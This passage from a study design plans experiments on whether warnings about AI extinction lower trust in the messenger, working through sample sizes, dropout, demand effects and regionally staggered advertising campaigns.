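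| −0.04 | −0.075 to −0.005 | A loss, perhaps too small to matter |
| −0.02 | −0.055 to +0.015 | Undecided |
| −0.01 | −0.045 to +0.025 | Any loss is too small to matter |

### Calculating the sample size

The number of people needed in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations is:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.05² = about 6,270

The 1.96 is the multiplier from a 95% confidence interval, and the 0.84 is the extra margin that raises the chance of a significant result from 50% to 80%. If the warnings have no effect, the same sample also has an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of 0.05.

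Adjusting for week 0 answers reduces the required sample, because those answers explain part of why people differ a year later. If the first and last answers have a correlation of *r*, the study needs only 1 − *r*² times as many people. With a correlation of 0.7, that is 0.51 × 6,270, or about 3,200. The number of recruits in the table is higher, to allow for losing 40% of them during the year.

| Correlation with the first answer | Final answers needed per arm | Recruits per arm | Recruits for five arms |
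|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,270 | 10,450 | 52,300 |
| 0.5 | 4,700 | 7,840 | 39,200 |
| 0.7 | 3,200 | 5,330 | 26,700 |
| 0.9 | 1,190 | 1,990 | 9,900 |

The cheapest way to raise the correlation between surveys, and so move down the table, is to ask several questions about the same attitude. In an experiment on abortion attitudes, Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, found that combining several questions raised this correlation from about 0.5 to 0.9. People hold firmer views on abortion than on a researcher they have just met, so 0.7 is a safer assumption, though even that may be too high. The first survey should therefore also ask about AI scientists in general, using the statements on credibility and prudence from Walter and colleagues, since the answers may predict trust in an unfamiliar scientist.

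The assumed loss of 40% lies within the range that long online studies have reported. All three studies below recruited through Prolific.

| Study | Share who answered again |
|---|---|
| *Retention of participants recruited to a multi-year longitudinal study via Prolific* | 77% after a year |
| *Mood symptoms predict COVID-19 pandemic distress but not vice versa* | 67% after six months, 42% after eighteen |
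| *The Road to Recovery* (British students) | 35% after a year |

If the new study kept only 35%, it would need about 9,100 recruits per arm instead of 5,330.

Some comparisons will be less precise. The study could detect a difference between warnings from researchers and campaigners, or between people who did and didn't read the rival message, only if the warnings' effect differed by at least about 0.10 standard deviations. If conservatives made up a third of the sample, the smallest detectable loss among them would be about 0.09 standard deviations. The study should still report the result for conservatives, because the endorsement Zhang studied slightly raised trust among Biden supporters but sharply lowered it among Trump supporters.

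Velez and colleagues paid $2 for each weekly survey and $10 for the final one. At those rates, paying participants would cost roughly $1 million. That is about an eighth of the $8 million budget of Protect What's Human, an American advertising campaign for AI regulation funded by the Future of Life Institute (Combs, 2026, *'Protect what's human'*). If a campaign were willing to accept a loss of 0.12 standard deviations, the study would need only about 930 recruits per arm.

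None of these people decides whether a messenger gets a meeting with a senator. A smaller parallel study could recruit 1,000 legislative aides and journalists, assign them to read either the extinction texts or the unrelated ones, and later offer them a briefing by the messenger on another subject. Even if everyone responded, the study could detect a loss only if it was at least about 0.18 standard deviations, or 0.13 with a good baseline measure.

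### How the study could fail

The most serious problem is dropout that differs between arms. Suppose 60% of the unrelated arm finish but only 56% of the extinction arm, and the extra 4% who drop out trust the messenger one standard deviation less than average. The remaining 56% would then trust the messenger about 0.07 standard deviations more than the full 60% would have (0.04 ÷ 0.56), which is enough to hide the loss the study is designed to detect.

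In *Testing persuasive messaging to encourage COVID-19 risk reduction*, dropout differed between messages by up to 8 percentage points within a single survey. Researchers can check for unequal dropout by comparing completion rates across arms, then comparing the week-0 answers of those who finished. Velez and colleagues ran both checks and found that about 81% had finished in every arm, with no sign that the arms had lost different kinds of people. If the arms differ, researchers can recalculate the result assuming that everyone missing from the extinction arm lost trust, and see whether their conclusion still holds.

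Participants may also guess the study's purpose and give the answers they think the researchers want. The newsletter and questions about several public figures besides the messenger help to disguise the purpose. To measure any remaining effect of guessing, the researchers could tell a small random group, just before the last survey, that they expect the warnings to have reduced trust. If this group gives lower ratings than the other participants, guessing can distort the results.

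Removing people who guess correctly would make the groups less alike. Brodeur and colleagues faced a similar problem when they planned to exclude anyone who couldn't name the study's two topics, AI and the environment. People in the control group, who had read nothing about energy, were more likely to answer AI and employment. The rule would have removed 111 more people and made the groups less alike, so the team relaxed it. Any test of attention should come before the first text.

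Participants in every arm will also see real news about AI. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a parent who came across apocalyptic warnings about AI while walking home. If half of the unrelated arm hears equivalent warnings from the same messenger elsewhere, a true loss of 0.05 will look like 0.025, and detecting it will take four times as many people. Each survey should therefore ask whether participants have recently seen the messenger discuss AI, so that a rising share of "yes" answers in the unrelated arm reveals the problem.

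The first survey should also ask what people think the messenger believes about AI. Zhang found that the endorsement reduced trust two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure it had happened. If people who already know the messenger's views lose less trust, the study is partly measuring reactions to views that weren't new to participants. Recruiting in several batches, a few months apart, keeps one dramatic event from reaching everyone at the same stage of the study.

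### Staggering an advertising campaign by region

A field version would replace the newsletters with real adverts and randomise when each region sees them. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) used this design in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, with about $2 million of advertising for Rick Perry in Texas. According to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, they randomised the start date in 18 of 20 media markets and surveyed voters every day without mentioning the adverts. People who don't know a survey is about an advert can't easily tailor their answers to it.

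Starting the adverts only a week or two apart in different regions would not reveal a lasting cost, because the comparison ends once every region has seen them. Some regions would have to wait a full year. A campaign may accept that delay if it can't afford to advertise everywhere at once.

The number of regions matters more than the number of people surveyed, because people in the same region share local news and politics. Suppose the correlation between the answers of two people in the same region is 0.01. With 1,000 interviews in each of 20 regions, each interview provides 1 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.01), or about an eleventh, as much information as an independent one. A study with these 20,000 interviews could detect a loss of about 0.13 standard deviations. If the same number of interviews were spread over 200 regions, it could detect a loss of about 0.06.

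Those figures describe the average loss across everyone in a region, including people who never saw an advert. Broockman and colleagues give the example of canvassers who reach 20% of the people they try to contact. An effect of 5 percentage points on the people reached averages 1 point across everyone they try to contact, and detecting it takes about 80,000 survey responses instead of 3,200. A field experiment is therefore more likely to detect a large public backlash than a small loss of trust.

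Online adverts can be assigned to smaller regions. In *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel*, researchers working across 13 American states showed the adverts in three-quarters of zip codes in some counties and one-quarter in others, choosing the counties at random. Assigning adverts by place also avoids a problem that *Independently testing prosocial interventions* describes. A platform's algorithm helps decide which users see an advert, so the people who see it are not a random group.

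An advertising platform can disrupt a study's timing. In a vaccination study in Bangladesh, Meta released the adverts for two arms eight days before those for the other two, according to *Impact of behavioral insights-informed social media campaigns on HPV vaccination in Bangladesh*. One of the late arms had only 44 people in its baseline survey. Researchers should get every advert approved before the first survey and recruit respondents outside the platform.

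A suitable campaign may already exist. According to *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026) on LessWrong, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute launched a campaign about extinction in November 2026, with plans for cinema adverts and outdoor advertising in New York. Outdoor adverts in a single city can't support a randomised comparison, but the institute could randomly choose which cities' cinemas show its adverts first.
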